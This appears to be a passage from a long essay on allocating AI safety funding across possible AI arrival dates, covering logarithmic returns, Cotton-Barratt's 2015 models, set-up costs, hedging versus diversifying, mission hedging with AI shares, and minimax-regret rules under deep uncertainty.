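The target weight for a scenario has to leave out neglectedness, because the funder already accounts for others' effort by subtracting it from the target. Leverage includes neglectedness, so using leverage-based weights penalises a crowded scenario twice.

In the worked example, the leverage-based weights are 0.0125, 0.0056 and 0.0010. If the funder mistakes these for target weights, the short scenario's target is so large that it receives all 100 units. The table compares the gain from this mistaken split with the gain from other splits.

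| How the funder divides 100 units | Short | Medium | Long | Gain, relative to the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort proportional to target weight | 51 | 49 | 0 | 100% |
| Same rule, with neglectedness counted twice | 100 | 0 | 0 | 84% |
| Equal thirds | 33 | 33 | 33 | 82% |
| Own money proportional to target weight, ignoring others | 25 | 45 | 30 | 81% |
| Everything on the largest target weight | 0 | 100 | 0 | 69% |

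Ignoring other people's effort does slightly more harm than counting it twice. Small errors matter very little, since any split that gives the short scenario 40 to 60 units and the medium one the rest achieves about 99 percent of the maximum. Debating whether the short scenario's share should be 45 or 55 percent is probably a waste of a funder's time.

Trevor Levin's distribution put 44 percent on the years before 2029, but his multiplier of 3 for that period rests partly on neglectedness. The 44 percent therefore shows where the next unit of work counts most, not what share of the whole field's effort the early period should get. If neglectedness explained his multipliers completely, the target shares of total effort would be the 15, 25, 20 and 40 percent he started from. A funder could still have good reason to spend everything on the early period if others were on course to leave it with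 less than its 15 percent.

In an imagined conversation from *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a speaker applies the rule correctly. One cause is 300 times as large as another but perhaps 100 times less tractable, so the speaker concludes, without considering neglectedness, that it should get three times the resources. The post disputes only that tractability is likely to differ by a factor of 100.

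A scenario can also receive little effort because it deserves little. If everyone else had already followed the rule, effort would be proportional to target weight, and the next unit would be worth the same in a scenario with 20 units as in one with 300. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* makes this point about causes in general, arguing that the more other funders share one's values, the less neglectedness indicates where money would do the most good. So low effort is a reason to fund a scenario only when it is low relative to the scenario's target weight.

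### Why unknown difficulty suggests logarithmic returns

The rule depends on the assumption that returns are logarithmic. The main argument for that assumption is that nobody knows how hard the problem is. Cotton-Barratt made this argument in an essay before his 2015 report. He imagines a problem that people solve completely once they have spent some amount *D* on it, and not at all before. If they knew *D*, the whole return would come from the last unit spent. For problems like building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a precise description of human values, people don't know *D* even to within a factor of ten.

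That kind of ignorance spreads the probability over several orders of magnitude. Without a particular reason to expect a difficulty of 1,000 instead of 10,000, it is reasonable to treat each tenfold range as about equally likely. If the difficulty lies somewhere between *x* and *y*, the chance of solving the problem with *z* units is then

$$\frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)} ,$$

and one more unit raises that chance by

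$$\frac{1}{z\,\ln(y/x)} .$$

So the value of another unit of effort is inversely proportional to the total effort so far. For example, if a problem could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, each doubling of effort adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years adds as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, but takes a tenth of the additional work.

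The argument can hold even if the distribution isn't exactly flat. Cotton-Barratt also tries a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very hard cases, and updates it on the failure of the work so far. The chance of success from the next unit is again a constant divided by *z*.

Extra effort raises the chance of success less when the range of possible difficulty is wider. A 1 percent increase in effort adds about 0.11 percentage points if the difficulty spans four orders of magnitude, and twice that if it spans two. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns about planners who ignore this. Suppose the world will put in 400 units of effort, a funder can add 100, and the best guess is that the problem takes 450. The funder might conclude that the grant will decide whether the problem is solved. But if the true difficulty could be anything from 10 to 100,000, the grant raises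 the chance of success by only 2.4 percentage points, which may still be well worth paying for.

AI safety consists of many problems, some technical and some political, so a single all-or-nothing problem is a poor model of it. Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to whole fields. If a field's problems range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, and the hard ones are no more valuable on average than the easy ones, then each tenfold range of difficulty contains about the same total benefit but takes ten times as much effort to finish as the range below. Returns to the field are then again roughly logarithmic, provided that no single discovery is worth far more than all the rest.

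He checked how far the result depends on researchers knowing which problems are easy. In one simulation, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before, and researchers work on all of them at once because they can't tell which are easier. Under logarithmic returns, the value of an additional unit of effort would halve as total effort rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units. In the simulation, it fell by a factor of only 1.4. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9, close to the prediction. The smaller field departs from the prediction because researchers are running out of problems, which doesn't seem to be the situation in AI safety.

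The historical evidence fits logarithmic returns but isn't strong. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries came at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States have followed the same pattern, though that may have other causes. A study by Roland Wagner-Döbler found logarithmic returns only in mature fields. In young fields, the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total number, which is much faster than logarithmic growth. The number of first-rate contributors is a doubtful measure of progress, but the finding matters here because AI safety is a young field.

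There is a more general formula for returns that diminish at other rates. If the value of the next unit is $a_t$ divided by total effort to the power $\eta$ (eta), then total effort in each funded scenario should be proportional to

$$a_t^{1/\eta} .$$

An $\eta$ of 1 gives logarithmic returns, 0.5 gives square-root returns, and 0 gives constant returns. The next table applies this to the worked example, with the same values of $a_t$ and the same effort from others.

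| Rate of diminishing returns | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\eta$ = 2, faster than logarithmic | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| $\eta$ = 1, logarithmic | 51 | 49 | 0 |
| $\eta$ = 0.5, square root | 27 | 73 | 0 |
| $\eta$ = 0.375 | 15 | 85 | 0 |
| $\eta$ = 0, constant | 0 | 100 | 0 |

If AI safety has the square-root returns that Wagner-Döbler found in young fields, the early share falls from about half to about a quarter. This matters more than most disagreements about the target weights. The long scenario gets nothing in any row. At every rate except constant returns, others' 300 units already more than cover it. Under constant returns, the medium scenario takes priority over it because its weight is higher.

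*Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, used the value in the 0.375 row in 2021 to model its funding of GiveWell, which recommends charities for the global poor. For grants in general, it usually defaulted to logarithmic returns. The difference depends on the supply of lesser opportunities, because returns fall slowly when a great many are nearly as good as the best. In a reply to the post, Cotton-Barratt still favoured the logarithmic model for the difficulty of finding important breakthroughs. He thought that funding research might be different, because a funder who advertises will find any amount of mediocre research to pay for.

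Extra thinking can also have sharply diminishing returns. According to *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, when someone generates many proposals and picks the best, for many distributions of quality the gain from generating more is at most logarithmic. It is slower still if quality follows a bell curve. The exception is when a few proposals are far better than the rest and a person can recognise them in advance. AI safety might be like that, since one good idea could be worth more than hundreds of ordinary papers. But a funder benefits only if they can recognise that idea before anyone has tested it, which is hard.

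Logarithmic returns therefore look like a sensible default for the whole field, with square-root returns as a serious alternative. Neither accounts for money arriving faster than people can use it, which Forethought expects on short timelines. If the short scenario in the worked example could absorb only 30 units, the other 21 should move to medium timelines. A later arrival might make extra money easier to use, because a funder with time to use human-level AI workers could employ any number of them at the same level of skill without recruiting them.

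### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt used logarithmic returns in his 2015 report to compare two problems. One was making AI safe if roughly human-level general AI came "soon", meaning by 2035. The other was making it safe if such AI came "later", meaning 20 to 70 years after the report. He left out longer timelines because work done in 2015 would probably matter less for them.

He built two models, each wrong in a different direction. The direct-work model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much work others do. The value of an extra unit of work on "soon" (*S*), relative to "later" (*L*), is then

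$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)} .$$

Here *p* is the probability of facing the problem, *n* measures how relevant present work will be, and *r* is the total work that people will do on the problem before the deadline. People in 2015 could guess better what would help with AI in 2025 than with AI in 2065. Cotton-Barratt calls this limit on foresight nearsightedness.

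The growth model assumes that work breeds more work. If effort on a problem grows exponentially by its own momentum, somebody who raises the total to date by 1 percent also makes it 1 percent higher at every later date. Under logarithmic returns, that 1 percent is worth the same whenever the deadline comes. Future effort cancels out, and only the work done so far, *h*, still matters:

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{h(L)}{h(S)} .$$

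Cotton-Barratt got the inputs by asking researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group where he worked. He collected eight estimates of the ratio of probabilities after a discussion, and five estimates of each other input without a discussion.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
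| Total work by the deadline, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, later to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the direct-work model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3, which makes work on "soon" about 3.3 times as valuable as work on "later". The growth model gives 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, which makes work on "later" about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the models. He concluded that the two kinds of work were of similar value, meaning that neither was hundreds of times better, and that work on "later" was useful mainly for attracting more people. He only weakly recommended doing more work on "soon". He also suspected that people would avoid this work for fear of looking silly, because early arrival is unlikely and the work would probably look like a waste afterwards.

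These numbers can't support much more than that. The lowest estimates in the table multiply to about 0.12 in the direct-work model, and the highest to about 153. This range overstates the disagreement, because no one person necessarily held all the lowest or all the highest views. But Cotton-Barratt noted that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion, and that the result depended heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. An undated abstract from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, describes a plan to estimate such parameters by systematically questioning experts and checking how well people had predicted what would help with past challenges.

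The report is often relevant to current arguments about short timelines, but its "soon" is much broader, covering all of today's short timelines and about half of the medium ones. The factor of 3.3 therefore doesn't show that preparing for 2028 is more valuable than preparing for 2034. The probabilities have also changed. If the other medians still held, "soon" would come out ahead in the growth model whenever its probability was more than a third of that of "later", and in the direct-work model whenever it was more than a fifteenth. Somebody who now thinks arrival by 2035 is as likely as arrival in the following 50 years would get a factor of 3 from the growth model and 15 from the direct-work model. However, the medians are eleven years old, and much of the work the respondents were trying to predict has since happened.

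The contrast between the models still holds. Direct research for a distant deadline competes with everything that people will do before then, while recruiting people to do that research doesn't compete in the same way. Delaney makes a similar distinction when he lists movement building among the work whose benefits come after exponential growth. In the worked example, a unit spent on the long scenario was worth 0.0010 and the last unit elsewhere was worth 0.0035. If a unit spent on recruitment now brought in more than 3.5 units of effort by the long deadline, while money for nearer dates brought in no extra effort, the long scenario would get a share of the effort. Recruitment would reach that multiple in about 13 years at 10 percent annual growth, and in less than six at 25 percent.

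Those are the rates at which the effective altruism community has grown, and a grant may not have the same effect. If governments take up AI safety because AI has become alarming, the field will grow whether or not anyone paid for recruitment in 2026, and the growth model will overstate the grant's effect by including people who would have joined anyway. Recruitment also has some time to grow before a medium deadline, which raises the threshold for the long scenario above 3.5. The growth model is still a good reason to doubt that long timelines should get nothing when the money would go to building a field.

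### When small amounts achieve little

For a new project, the first unit of money is often the least valuable, contrary to what the argument so far assumes. *A cause can be too neglected* (saulius, 2020) describes how its author used to see it as an advantage that almost nobody worked on problems such as the treatment of baitfish or of rodents sold as food for pet snakes. He came to see it as a disadvantage too, because someone who starts from nothing has to build up the knowledge and then probably found an organisation in which every employee is a beginner. A commenter added that funders who spread their money over many neglected causes may never get far past the set-up costs of any of them.

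Returns can also increase before they diminish when a task includes a fixed amount of unavoidable work. Cotton-Barratt's example is a task with one part of unknown difficulty and a routine part that is certain to take 1,000 units of work. The first 1,000 units can't complete the task on their own, but the chance of success may rise quickly after that. An emergency plan for an AI company could be like this if it is useless until it covers all of the company's most important systems.

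In *Resource allocation when projects have ranges of increasing returns*, the economists Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2008) work out how to divide a budget among projects whose benefits follow an S-shaped curve, in which small investments achieve little, larger ones achieve a lot, and returns diminish beyond some point. They cite data on 4,274 lines of business in which the chance of obtaining any patent followed this curve as research spending rose.

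Each project has a funding level at which the benefit per dollar is highest. If the total budget is below that level for every project, the funder should give it all to the project that would produce the most benefit with it. A large enough budget should be split among all the projects. In one example with two identical projects, a budget below 1 should go entirely to one project, and a budget above 1.225 should be split equally. Between those two values, both projects should get money but in unequal amounts, and as the budget grows, the better-funded project should get less and the other should get more.

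A set-up cost has a similar effect on the worked example. Suppose the funder must pay a fixed amount in each scenario before further money counts as effort there. Splitting between short and medium timelines remains best while this cost is below about 16 units. Above that, the funder should put all 100 units into short timelines. At a cost of 30, splitting leaves 40 units for useful work, while concentrating leaves 70 and does about a third more good. With a budget of 1,000 units and the same set-up cost, funding both is again far better than funding either alone.

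Set-up costs therefore matter most to small funders, and to any funder entering an area with no existing organisations. Most work on short timelines can use organisations that already exist, so a donor can give a small amount to one of them and get close to the full marginal value. But a funder who spent 5 percent of a modest budget on building an AI safety community in China might achieve almost nothing, and would do better to fund it adequately or not at all.

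## Hedging compared with diversifying

In the worked example with 100 units to spend, the funder did best by putting about 51 into short timelines and 49 into medium ones. Such a split is diversifying, though people often call it a hedge. Because returns diminish, the funder gives up no expected good by making it.

Hedging in the strict sense lowers the expected gain. If the same funder particularly dreads an early arrival and moves to 70 units for short timelines and 30 for medium, the expected gain falls by about 2 percent. The money then achieves 18 percent more if AI arrives early and 33 percent less if it arrives in the 2030s. Putting all 100 units into short timelines would achieve 41 percent more in the early case but reduce the expected gain by 16 percent. Small hedges lose little because, at the best split, the last unit adds the same expected gain on either timeline.

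Some donors use "hedging" to describe an investment strategy. Mission hedging means holding assets that should rise in value if AI progresses quickly, so that the donor has more to spend in the scenario where money is most needed. It changes how much a donor will have in each scenario, whereas hedging and diversifying across timelines divide a fixed budget.

The AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna made an early case for a portfolio in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017), writing that the field needed to "hedge our bets". She wanted to spread research over different assumptions about AI rather than over arrival dates. These included how closely future systems will resemble present ones, and whether it is better to specify a safety goal explicitly or have the system learn it from human feedback. She argued that a portfolio makes it more likely that at least some researchers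 will be right.

That is an argument for diversifying. If two assumptions each have a 30 percent chance of being true and can't both be true, the chance that at least one of two teams is on the right track is 60 percent if they work from different assumptions and 30 percent if they share one. Krakovna's portfolio would also have covered different arrival dates to some extent, since AI built in 2028 will probably resemble today's systems more than AI built in 2045 will.

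### Whether Ord's hedge is a hedge

Ord recommends hedging against AI that comes soon, when people are least prepared, by giving short timelines somewhat more weight than their probability alone would justify. He thinks governments, academics and civil society should do more of this hedging.

However, a funder with no special fear of the early scenario would also accept Ord's reason. He says that AI safety is likely to be more neglected now than later, and weighting a date by its leverage already accounts for that. He compares a government that ignores short timelines to a mayor who ignores a 20 percent chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. The mayor doesn't need to be risk-averse to prepare, because any precaution that would save more than five times its cost in an eruption is worth buying on expected value alone.

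The same test works for timelines. Ord gives a 20 percent chance of arrival within five years. Suppose returns are logarithmic and a planner wants to put 40 percent of all effort into preparing for an arrival in that period. That split has the highest expected value if a 1 percent increase in effort does about 2.7 times as much good for an early arrival as for a later one. If the planner thinks the ratio is 1.5, the best share is about 27 percent, and the other 13 percentage points are a hedge in the strict sense.

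A funder's reason for overweighting early arrival dates affects when they should stop. If the reason is leverage, which falls as funding grows, they should stop once the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Someone hedging out of dread has no stopping point until they decide how much expected good they are willing to lose. Ord suspects that people working on AI safety have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early arrival. If his advice is about leverage, they can check whether they have gone too far by comparing what the next grant would achieve for each arrival date.

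### When a donor should back one option

Most individual donors have no reason to diversify. The economist Steven Landsburg argued this in *Giving your all* (1997), a Slate column. Someone who gives $100 to the anti-poverty charity CARE rather than the American Cancer Society has judged that CARE will do more good with it. The gift is far too small to change how much CARE needs the next $100, so the same judgement applies to later gifts. As Econlib (2008) put it when discussing the argument, only somebody extremely wealthy and extremely generous could turn the world's most important cause into the second most important by donating to it.

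Uncertainty about timelines doesn't justify splitting the money. A donor who gives 60 percent of her money to prepare for one date and 40 percent for another, because those are their probabilities, is like someone who bets on heads 60 percent of the time and tails the rest because a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. The bettor wins 52 percent of her bets, but she would win 60 percent if she always bet on heads. A donor who doubts her estimates should adjust them, but she should still give everything to whichever option then looks best.

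In *Should we give to more than one charity?* (2019), the philosopher James Snowden agrees that giving to one charity maximises expected value in simple cases. He finds that there can be good reasons to split donations in more realistic cases, but that the most persuasive ones apply to large grant-making institutions.

How large a budget has to be depends on how much effort the best option already has and how far ahead it is. Let $E$ be the existing effort on the best option and $r$ the value of its next unit divided by the value of the runner-up's next unit. With logarithmic returns, the best option keeps its lead until the donor has spent

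$$B^* = E\,(r-1) .$$

In the worked example, *E* was 20 units and *r* was 2.2, so the funder should spend 24 units on short timelines before funding anything else. Now suppose others are spending $200 million on an early scenario and the next dollar there does 5 percent more good than anywhere else. Splitting then makes sense only for a donor with more than $10 million. Someone giving $10,000 should split only if the good done by the next dollar differs by less than 0.005 percent between the two options, in which case the choice hardly matters. With square-root returns, the $10 million threshold roughly doubles.

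The threshold can be much lower for a single organisation. *How many causes should you give to?* argues that most charities are large enough that the ten-thousandth dollar does about as much good as the first. But an AI safety group with a budget of $500,000 and the same 5 percent advantage would lose its lead after a gift of $25,000. The EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* therefore makes an exception for very small charities as well as very large gifts.

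Learning may be another exception. Brian Tomasik recommends trying many charity start-ups to see which work best, including some that look slightly worse at first. This makes sense for projects that give quick feedback, such as a training programme, where a donor can find out within two years whether graduates get jobs in AI safety. But preparing for both 2028 and 2045 doesn't reveal which date is correct. A donor whose gifts are too small to produce much evidence may also do better to wait for someone else's results.

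In *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas?* (2016), Michael Dickens argued that even large foundations should concentrate their grants, because returns in the most promising causes are unlikely to diminish quickly enough to justify spreading money widely. This is plausible for a field like global health, which can absorb enormous sums, but less convincing for preparing for one possible AI arrival date, where a large funder might double or triple the total effort.

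### Aversion to bad outcomes and aversion to making no difference

The case for concentrating assumes that donors want as much expected good as possible. The philosopher Lara Buchak disputes this in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023), arguing that wanting to avoid risk can be a good reason to divide money among several organisations instead of giving it all to the most promising one. In a 2019 chapter responding to Buchak's earlier work on risk, Snowden distinguishes choices about one's own welfare from choices about other people's, and argues that donors should maximise expected welfare when a gamble affects others. Snowden (2015) allows one practical exception for donors who fear that a failed gift would weaken their motivation, since they might reasonably choose safer options so that they keep giving.

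The choice between hedging and diversifying depends on what the donor wants to avoid. In *On the desire to make a difference* (2022), Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues describe a donor choosing between two health charities, each with a 50 percent chance of doing no good. Splitting the gift cuts the chance that he achieves nothing from 50 percent to perhaps 25. This makes his own contribution less risky but may not make the world any less risky. A donor averse to the first kind of risk can even have reason to make the opposite choice from one averse to the second.

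Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive early or late. Without the funder's help, the world will be worth 20 if AI arrives early and 60 if it arrives late. The funder has 10 units to allocate. Each unit aimed at the early date adds 1 if AI arrives early, and each unit aimed at the late date adds 1.2 if it arrives late. Returns don't diminish. To represent risk aversion, suppose the funder cares about the square root of either the good it does or the total value of the world, so that each extra unit of good or value counts for less.

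| What the funder wants | Early / late units | World if early | World if late | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most expected good | 0 / 10 | 20 | 72 | 6.0 |
| To avoid having made little difference | 4.5 / 5.5 | 24.5 | 66.5 | 5.5 |
| To avoid a bad outcome for the world | 10 / 0 | 30 | 60 | 5.0 |

The funder who worries about making little difference splits the money, while the one who worries about the world puts everything into the early date, because things will be worst in that case. Greaves and colleagues describe a similar contrast before an election whose result is hard to predict. Someone who wants to be sure of influence afterwards befriends both parties, while someone worried about the country befriends only the party whose victory would be worse for it.

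Greaves and colleagues argue that being risk-averse about one's own impact conflicts with simply wanting the world to be better. Their argument fits the case of two possible AI arrival dates well. Suppose the dates are equally likely, and without help the world will be worth 0 after an early arrival and 10 after a late one. One plan adds 10 in both cases, so the world ends up at 10 or 20. Another adds 21 after an early arrival and nothing after a late one, so the world ends up at 21 or 10. Both plans give the world a 50% chance of 10, but the other outcome is 21 under the second plan and 20 under the first. Anyone who cares only about how the world turns out should prefer the second plan, but a funder who wants to be sure of making a difference may well choose the first.

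Such preferences can also make a group of funders do worse together. In another of their examples, two people each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, and a risky one, which saves either none or four. Exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed. If both people choose the risky project, they are certain to save four lives, the same number as if both chose the safe one, but without the harm. Similarly, one funder who backs only work for short timelines and another who backs only work for long ones can protect the field as well as two who each split their money, and may have fewer set-up costs.

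Greaves and colleagues don't claim that wanting to make a difference is always wrong. Someone may want to make a difference because it makes their life more meaningful, and Snowden's point about motivation also applies. But these reasons concern the donor, and they seem weak grounds for moving millions of dollars away from the work that would do the most good.

Aversion to bad outcomes for the world is more defensible, but in one important case it changes nothing. Suppose a funder cares only whether an AI takeover happens, and *P* is the overall probability of avoiding one. Whatever value *u* the funder places on each outcome, the expected value is

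$$u(\text{takeover}) + P\,\bigl[u(\text{no takeover}) - u(\text{takeover})\bigr] .$$

The funder's expected utility is highest when the probability of avoiding a takeover is highest, however much the funder dreads a takeover. The best split is therefore the one that most reduces the probability of takeover across all dates, and the ordinary calculation already gives this split.

Risk aversion about the world can justify a different split only when outcomes come in degrees, as in the table. Even then, it doesn't automatically favour short timelines. Forethought thinks takeover is more likely if AI arrives early, but Taylor estimated that a future without takeover would have the lowest value if AI arrived in 2045. A funder would first have to decide which date has the worse prospects overall.

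### Worldview diversification

Large funders have another reason to split their funding, called worldview diversification. A worldview here is a set of beliefs about what matters and what kinds of evidence to trust. Coefficient Giving, for example, keeps separate portfolios for global health and global catastrophic risks instead of giving everything to whichever has the higher estimated value per dollar.

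Different worldviews may measure good on scales that nobody knows how to compare. Suppose a funder has 90 percent confidence in a worldview on which preventing an early AI takeover matters most, and a grant for this does 10 units of good. The funder has 10 percent confidence in another worldview, on which the quality of the far future matters most, and a grant that prepares for AI arriving late does 1,000 units of good on that worldview's scale. Multiplying confidence by units gives 9 for the first grant and 100 for the second, so the entire budget goes to the worldview that the funder thinks is probably wrong. If a unit on the second scale is worth only a twentieth as much as a unit on the first, the result reverses, to 9 against 5. Giving each worldview its own budget prevents a guess about the exchange rate from deciding where all the money goes.

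Separate budgets do less good if the funder has compared values correctly, so they are partly a hedge against mistakes in that comparison. This reasoning doesn't apply to every disagreement about timelines, since whether AI will arrive in 2028 or 2045 is mostly a question of fact, which a funder can handle with probabilities. The case for separate budgets is stronger when the dates come with different goals, such as preventing takeover on short timelines and improving the future on long ones.

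Diversifying matters most for a funder that provides much of a field's money, because its choice may decide whether anyone works on a worldview's priorities. A small donor can give to whichever worldview's priorities look most underfunded and leave the overall balance to others.

### Investing in AI as a hedge

A donor who thinks money will do more good if AI comes early could buy shares in AI companies. If AI progresses quickly, the shares should rise just when the money is most valuable. Let *R* be the return on an investment and *m* the value of a dollar to safety work, scaled so that it averages 1. Ignoring ordinary financial risk, the investment's expected usefulness is

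$$\mathbb{E}[mR] = \mathbb{E}[R] + \rho\,\sigma_m\,\sigma_R .$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the return and the value of a dollar, and the two $\sigma$ terms measure how much each varies. The last term is the benefit of the hedge, which depends on how unpredictable AI progress is and how closely the investment follows it, not on the expected speed of progress.

*Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, an analysis using data up to 2022, tried to estimate these quantities. It starts with a donor with half their money in an existing holding, such as shares in one company, and the rest in a diversified portfolio. The donor sells a little of the holding and can buy either AI-related shares or more of the diversified portfolio. The main version of the model assumes that the value of another dollar rises in proportion to AI progress.

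Nobody can measure the volatility of AI progress directly, so the analysis used substitutes. The revenue of American industries varied by 18 to 20 percent a year around its trend, and progress on AI benchmarks by about 15 percent. Forecasts on Metaculus implied a volatility of 4 to 9 percent. The forecasts are the most relevant to transformative AI but provide the least data. The estimates averaged about 12 percent.

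AI-related investments followed AI progress only loosely. The correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns averaged about 0.2. An index of chip companies had a correlation of 0.17 with AI benchmark results, barely above the 0.15 for the whole American stock market. According to the analysis, a simple hedging portfolio would reach a correlation of 0.3 at best, and even a carefully designed one was unlikely to exceed 0.5. If the correlation is 0.3, progress varies by 12 percent and shares vary by 25 percent, the hedge is worth about 0.9 percentage points of return a year.

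Mission hedging has to compete with borrowing money to buy more of a diversified portfolio, which in the model has a higher expected return than AI shares at the same level of risk. If the alternative is a mix of the world's shares and bonds, the hedge needs a correlation with AI progress of about 0.25 when that progress varies by 20 percent, 0.3 when it varies by 15 percent, and 0.5 when it varies by 10 percent. The product of correlation and volatility is roughly 5 percent in each case. Multiplying the best simple portfolio's correlation by the average volatility gives 3.7 percent, so mission hedging falls slightly short. It does worse against a portfolio of shares chosen because they are cheap or have recently risen, which has a higher expected return than the market in the analysis.

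In a second version of the model, where a donor's wealth simply grows until transformative AI arrives, no plausible inputs favoured the hedge. The analysis put a 70 percent probability on its overall conclusion that AI safety donors should not move more money into mission hedging. Donors who can't borrow may be an exception, because they lose the diversified portfolio's main advantage. Buying AI shares might also speed up AI development, according to the analysis, although in one calculation it cited, selling them had a negligible effect.

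One reader replied that people often confuse mission hedging with the belief that markets underestimate AI. The author agreed that the two are separate. Buying shares because they are too cheap is ordinary investing, but it can still change the result. Even on assumptions unfavourable to the hedge, AI shares would have to beat the stock market by only one percentage point a year to look better than the global mix. The same reader pointed out that investors might recognise AI's importance long before it transforms the economy, which makes the timing hard to get right. Another critic pointed out that volatility reduces compound growth. If AI shares have the same average annual return as the market but vary by 30 percent instead of 15, a compound return of 5 percent falls to 1.6 percent.

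The case for the hedge is probably weaker now because AI shares have become so popular. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who buy them to protect themselves in case AI displaces their own consumption. If many investors do this, they will bid up the price and lower the return that a charitable buyer can expect. The model is only theoretical, but paying extra for protection would undermine the 2022 analysis's assumption that AI shares would do as well as the wider stock market.

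Many safety donors are heavily exposed to AI through stakes in companies such as Anthropic, whereas the 2022 model assumed that they had no hedge. Forethought expects that if AI arrives early, these donors will have more money than they have time to spend well. If so, an extra dollar may be worth less than it would be if AI arrived late, and AI shares would pay out when money is least useful. A crash in AI shares could be a sign that AI will take longer to arrive. It would shrink these donors' budgets just as slow projects, such as building a new research field, became more worthwhile. A donor who wants to fund such projects has good reason to sell some AI shares before any crash.

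## Choosing an allocation when the probabilities are not trusted

Every calculation so far has started from a probability for each arrival date, which some funders can't supply. Half of a foundation's board might give a 20 percent chance that AI arrives early while the other half gives 50 percent, and months of argument might change nobody's mind. One person can also consider both numbers without being confident in either.

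In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), then working with the American policy research organisation RAND, call this deep uncertainty. They use the term when analysts don't know, or decision-makers can't agree on, how the main forces interact, what probabilities to use, or how to value the outcomes. AI timelines plausibly involve all three problems.

A funder faces deep uncertainty when they can't settle on a probability distribution over timelines. Having a broad distribution is different, because a funder who trusts one can use it to maximise expected value, however wide it is. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord asks how to plan with "deeply uncertain AI timelines", but his answer still gives each date a probability.

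### Three rules for one budget

Suppose the board puts a share *a* of its budget into short-timeline work, which does $20\sqrt{a}$ units of good if AI comes early and none if it comes late. The rest does $10\sqrt{1-a}$ units if AI comes late and none if it comes early. If *p* is the probability of early arrival, the expected value is

$$20p\sqrt{a} + 10(1-p)\sqrt{1-a} ,$$

which is highest when

$$\frac{a}{1-a} = \left(\frac{2p}{1-p}\right)^2 .$$

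A board member who gives early arrival a 20 percent chance should therefore want *a* = 0.2, and one who gives it 50 percent should want *a* = 0.8, so they disagree about where 60 percent of the money should go.

The simplest option is to average the forecasts, as Ord suggests doing when experts disagree. With equal weights, the chance of early arrival is 35 percent and the best *a* is about 0.54. But each weight expresses how much the board trusts a forecaster, and people who can't agree on the probability of a date may not agree on the weights either.

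Maximin needs no probabilities. The board picks the allocation whose worst possible result is best. Here that is *a* = 0.2, which does 8.9 units of good whenever AI arrives. The weakness of maximin is that its answer depends on what the board counts. Suppose the board counts the total value of the world instead of its own contribution, and the world will be worth 20 units more after a late arrival whatever the board does. Early arrival is then the worst case under every allocation, so maximin puts the whole budget there. Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe this reliance on only the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are, as a central objection to maximin.

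Minimax regret avoids that problem. The regret of an allocation in a scenario is the gap between what it achieves there and what the best allocation for that scenario would have achieved. The board picks the allocation whose largest regret is smallest. With perfect foresight it could have done 20 units of good in the early case or 10 in the late one, so the regrets are

$$20(1-\sqrt{a}) \quad\text{and}\quad 10(1-\sqrt{1-a}) .$$

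Raising *a* reduces the regret from early arrival and increases the regret from late arrival, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. That happens at *a* = 0.64, where both are 4. The calculation uses no probabilities, and adding 20 units to every late outcome doesn't change the regrets, because the best achievable late outcome also rises by 20.

| Rule | Share for early work | Good if early | Good if late | Largest regret | Expected value at 20% | Expected value at 50% |
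|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at 20%, or maximin | 0.20 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 11.1 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Average of the two forecasts | 0.54 | 14.7 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 8.4 | 10.7 |
| Minimax regret | 0.64 | 16.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 11.0 |
| Expected value at 50% | 0.80 | 17.9 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 7.2 | 11.2 |

For someone who gives early arrival a 20 percent chance, the minimax regret allocation loses about 11 percent of expected value, compared with less than 2 percent for someone who gives it a 50 percent chance. Each would lose 20 percent under the other's preferred allocation, so the compromise looks fairly attractive to a divided board.

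But 0.64 is also the share that maximises expected value when early arrival has a 40 percent chance. A funder who follows minimax regret acts as if they believed that probability, though it comes entirely from the payoffs and not from anything about AI. Someone with good reason to think 40 percent is far too high shouldn't be comfortable with that allocation.

The answer also changes if the board measures regret as a percentage of the best achievable result. In the example, this gives an even split. Lempert and his co-authors include this measure because losing $100 may bother people more when the most they could have made was $200 than when it was $1 million. Absolute regret seems the better measure for a funder who wants to do good, since a unit of good counts the same whether the total is large or small.

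### Splitting even when returns don't diminish

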